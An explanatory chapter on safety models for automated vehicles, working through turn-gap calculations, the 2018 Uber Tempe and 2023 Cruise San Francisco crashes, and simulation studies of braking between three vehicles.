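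Now suppose a cyclist follows the oncoming car. The ego vehicle lets the car pass and sets off when the cyclist is 20 m from the ego vehicle's path. At a steady 5 m/s she arrives after 4.0 s, just before the ego vehicle's rear bumper clears the cycle lane. The model now needs her distance and speed too, and the ego vehicle has to drive 2 m further. The car may also have hidden her, so the model needs to include how far the ego vehicle can see along the cycle lane.

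A cyclist behind the ego vehicle instead affects the fallback, which is to break off the turn. If the ego vehicle does this at the last possible moment, it stops from 3.9 m/s within 1.25 m. A cyclist following at the same speed, who reacts in one second and brakes at 3 m/s², must be at least 5.1 m behind to avoid hitting it. If she is closer, the ego vehicle should wait for a gap in traffic in which it won't have to break off the turn.

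A hidden second lane is more dangerous. Suppose a van has stopped 20 m short of the ego vehicle's path and hides the lane beside it. If the van set off at 2 m/s², it would cover only 15 m in 3.9 s, so a one-lane model classifies the situation as safe. But if the ego vehicle can see only 25 m of the second lane, a car doing 17 m/s could arrive 1.5 s after coming into view. Better limits on the van's behaviour can't correct this error. The model must include the free distance in the second lane, and the ego vehicle may have to stop at the edge of that lane to measure it.

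Engineers can run a conformance test on recorded oncoming cars, looking 3.9 s ahead. If most violations happen just after the lights turn amber, because drivers speed up to get through, the state of the lights is worth adding as a variable, with a higher acceleration limit for amber. Engineers can also find needless waits in the same recordings. A car 60 m away that holds 14 m/s arrives after 4.3 s, so the 69 m rule would make the ego vehicle wait, whereas the rule with a second check would let it turn.

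If many of the needless waits are for cars that turn off the road, engineers can add the indicator to the model after all. They then have to test this addition separately, because drivers sometimes forget to switch the indicator off, and the ego vehicle would now be relying on it.

### Where to look when a model fails

When a model fails, the cause may be its variables, its limits, the measurements or the fallback, and each appears differently in the recordings.

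| Fault | What the recordings show |
|---|---|
| Variables | Two road users touch, or nearly touch, while every tracked quantity looks safe |
| Limits | A road user moves outside the predicted set |
| Measurements | A tracked quantity jumps, disappears or disagrees with another sensor |
| Fallback | The ego vehicle carries out the manoeuvre as designed and still causes or suffers a collision |

Some failures described earlier are easy to classify. The steering delay of the experimental car X1 was a fault in the fallback, because the car couldn't swerve as quickly as its table assumed. In the crash that led to Zoox's recall in 2025, the software's overconfident prediction acted as too narrow a limit. Other crashes involved several faults, and official investigations of two of them are detailed enough to tell the faults apart.

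### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the software's records that the car was driving at about 45 mph (20 m/s) and that its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 100 m away. With a response time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car at that speed stops in 39 m.

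| Time before impact | Object class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
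| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the earlier positions. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Only the class "pedestrian" could have led to a predicted path across the road, and the software never assigned that class to her. According to the NTSB, the software was not designed to account for jaywalking pedestrians.

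The only variables needed were the woman's position and velocity, whatever her class. The measurements failed because the software discarded her velocity each time it reclassified her. The limits also failed, because the software in effect gave unknown objects a top speed of zero. Since the woman reached the car's path, any model that allowed unknown objects to move at walking speed would have included that possibility. The car would then have had to react no later than about two seconds before the impact, while it still had room to stop.

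After a change of class, the software predicted that the object would stay where it was, but the next measurements showed it moving. A conformance test on recordings of ordinary drives past people crossing the road, without any crash, would probably have found the same mismatch.

The fallback then made the failure worse by delaying the braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it first suppressed braking for one second, without alerting the human operator, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the car could still avoid the collision after that second, it braked as hard as the two limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gently. In Tempe, the second of suppression began 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the car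 hit the woman at 39 mph.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. But this also delays the fallback in real emergencies. Better measurements or another variable can reduce false alarms without this delay. The limit on how quickly braking could change was another weakness. At 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 s to build from zero to 7 m/s², so the car couldn't have reached its full permitted braking in time even without the delay.

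As the final safeguard, the operator was supposed to take over in an emergency. She spent about a third of the drive looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The ego vehicle relied on her being able to take over but didn't check whether she could, even though a camera recorded where she was looking.

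The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with the emergency braking switched on. It braked 1.4 seconds before the predicted impact and avoided a collision in 17 of the simulations, because the slower car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations show how much a late, simple intervention could have achieved, but they don't prove that it would have saved her that night, because Volvo ran them itself and assumed ideal sensors.

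Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and to brake at the permitted maximum even when braking can only reduce the speed of an impact. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking available during automated driving.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 began when a human-driven Nissan in the next lane threw a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The engineering consultancy Exponent wrote the most detailed account, an analysis that Cruise commissioned and later filed with California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

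The robotaxi had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly, and its predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision between them. But its planner checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's own path, not whether they might hit each other and what could follow. A model that treats each road user separately would also miss this, because it has no variable for the gap between two other road users. Limits on how pedestrians can move couldn't help either, because limits wide enough to include someone thrown across a lane would prevent a car from driving past people at all.

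Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. A rough calculation suggests that this depends on when the reaction begins. The robotaxi was travelling at about 18 mph (8 m/s). At that speed, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops in a little over 9 m. When the pedestrian separated from the Nissan, the robotaxi had about 9.5 m left before the point of contact, so the outcome would have been very close. When the Nissan first hit her, it had about 23 m. An emergency stop at that moment would have been enough, but the planner would have had to treat a collision in another lane as grounds for stopping.

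The robotaxi began to brake and steer only a quarter of a second before it hit her, at 18.6 mph. It stopped, but within a tenth of a second it moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again 8.8 seconds after first touching her, because its software had detected that one wheel was turning differently from the others.

Collision avoidance does not apply after contact, because the gap is already zero. The robotaxi's software chose its response to a collision based on the kind of road user involved, the estimated severity and the side of the car that had made contact. Just before the impact, the sensors it used to locate the pedestrian could detect only her raised leg. The software classified the collision as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane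 and should have been allowed to stay there, but a map error made the software reject that position.

Exponent says the root cause of the second movement was that the car mistook the impact for a side collision, which would make the failure one of measurement. It lists the map error as a contributing factor. The fallback of pulling over was at least as much to blame, since neither error would have mattered if the car had stayed still after hitting a person. Staying still would have been right wherever she was, whereas pulling over was safe only if nobody lay under or in front of the car. Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after many impacts because a stationary car can block traffic and cause another collision. Designers have to weigh that risk against the chance that someone is trapped.

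Changing object classes contributed greatly to the Tempe crash. The robotaxi's classification of the pedestrian also became unreliable in the last two seconds, but this did not affect its response after the impact. When choosing a response, the software treated everything as a pedestrian unless it was a motor vehicle or another large object, so it didn't matter whether it recognised her. Using fewer classes protected this part of the system from the classification error, but not from the error about her position.

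Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 systems and estimates that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles. The company had driven just over five million miles at the time. At those rates, the probability of no such event in five million miles is 61% to 95%. Road testing was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault, but engineers could have found it by asking, as part of step 2, what the fallback assumes about people near the car. Cruise changed the software and says the robotaxi would have remained stationary with the new version.

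### When braking invites a collision from behind

Braking for the car ahead can cause a collision with the vehicle behind. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit them from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of the test cars were braking, so the figure shows only that rear-end collisions were common.

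Suppose three cars drive at 20 m/s with 10 m between them, and the ego vehicle is in the middle. The front car brakes at 6 m/s² and stops after 33.3 m. The ego vehicle starts to brake 0.5 s after the front car does, and the rear car starts 0.8 s after the front car does, also at 6 m/s². The ego vehicle must brake at 6 m/s² or harder to avoid hitting the front car, but at no more than 6.8 m/s² to avoid being hit from behind. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the rear car hits it at about 11 km/h.

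The ego vehicle cannot avoid a collision if the gap behind it is only 5 m. It would have to stop within 43.3 m to avoid hitting the front car but travel at least 44.3 m to avoid being hit from behind. When the outer two cars have the same speed and the same brakes, the two gaps must add up to at least that speed times the last driver's delay, which is 16 m in this example. With a more realistic human delay of 1.5 s, they must add up to at least 30 m.

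The delays and braking rates in this example come from *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025), which simulates three vehicles that warn each other by radio. The paper compares ways for the middle vehicle to brake in 10,000 random emergencies, with gaps of 5 to 10 m and speeds of 18 to 22 m/s. It measures harm by the vehicles' masses and the square of their speed difference on impact.

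| How the middle vehicle brakes | Runs with a collision | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| As hard as it can | 93.9% | 33.6 |
| At the constant rate that causes least harm | 85.2% | 9.9 |
| As a trained network decides, unless the constant rate would cause less harm (two versions) | 59.0% and 59.7% | 5.7 and 5.6 |

Braking as hard as possible was clearly the worst choice. On average, it did more harm when the gaps were longer, because the middle vehicle had better brakes than the one behind and the difference in their speeds had more time to grow before the impact. The network could vary its braking over time, and in one case it accelerated towards the front vehicle before braking hard.

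Many of the remaining collisions were probably unavoidable. If all three vehicles drive at 20 m/s, about two thirds of the possible pairs of gaps add up to less than 16 m. The speeds in the test varied, so this isn't an exact lower bound on the collision rate, but the observed rate of 59% reflects the short gaps more than the quality of the braking.

Wang and colleagues also tested a network whose training they had cut short. On its own, it collided less often than the best constant braking (75% against 85%) but caused more harm on average (12.2 against 9.9). When they used a simple calculation to choose between the network and constant braking in each emergency, the collision rate fell to 60% and the average harm to 7.4. This is another case of a reduced model supervising a learned one. The calculation relies on each vehicle correctly reporting how hard it can brake, so a lorry with worn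 brakes could cause a wrong choice.

The other study tests a controller that ignores the vehicle behind. Chen, Gong and Yang (2025), in *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, simulated a middle car that brakes at 7.5 m/s² as soon as its time-to-collision with the car ahead falls below 1.4 s. They compared this rule with a trained network that uses the gaps in front and behind and the speeds and accelerations of all three vehicles. They simulated 400 combinations of braking by the outer two vehicles, 100 times each. Among the cases that left enough room for the middle car, the simple rule avoided a collision in 37% and the network in 99%.

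The simple rule lacked the variables it needed. In one scenario, the automated vehicle using the rule braked safely when a car was following, but a truck with weaker brakes hit it from behind. The network had learned to leave room for the truck, so when a truck cut in behind the vehicle it controlled, the vehicle briefly accelerated even though the car ahead was already braking.

The comparison doesn't show that a network is necessary. The simple rule was at a disadvantage because time-to-collision can trigger braking only once the gap is closing. A fairer comparison would use a rule that applies stopping distances to both neighbours. Chen and colleagues didn't test one, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the extra variables and how much from learning. Even a 1% failure rate in avoidable emergencies would be a serious weakness in real traffic.

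In both studies, the fallback contributes to the problem because full braking is safe only if the driver behind has left enough room. If she hasn't, she may be responsible for the collision under RSS, but the ego vehicle can still try to prevent it.

Engineers can account for the vehicle behind while keeping the guarantee for the one ahead. They treat the braking rate required for the front car as a fixed minimum and use the gap behind only to choose among the permitted rates. In the example with 10 m gaps ahead and behind, the ego vehicle would brake at between 6 and 6.8 m/s² instead of 7. With only 5 m behind it, it would brake at 6 m/s², stop just short of the front car and be hit from behind at low speed.
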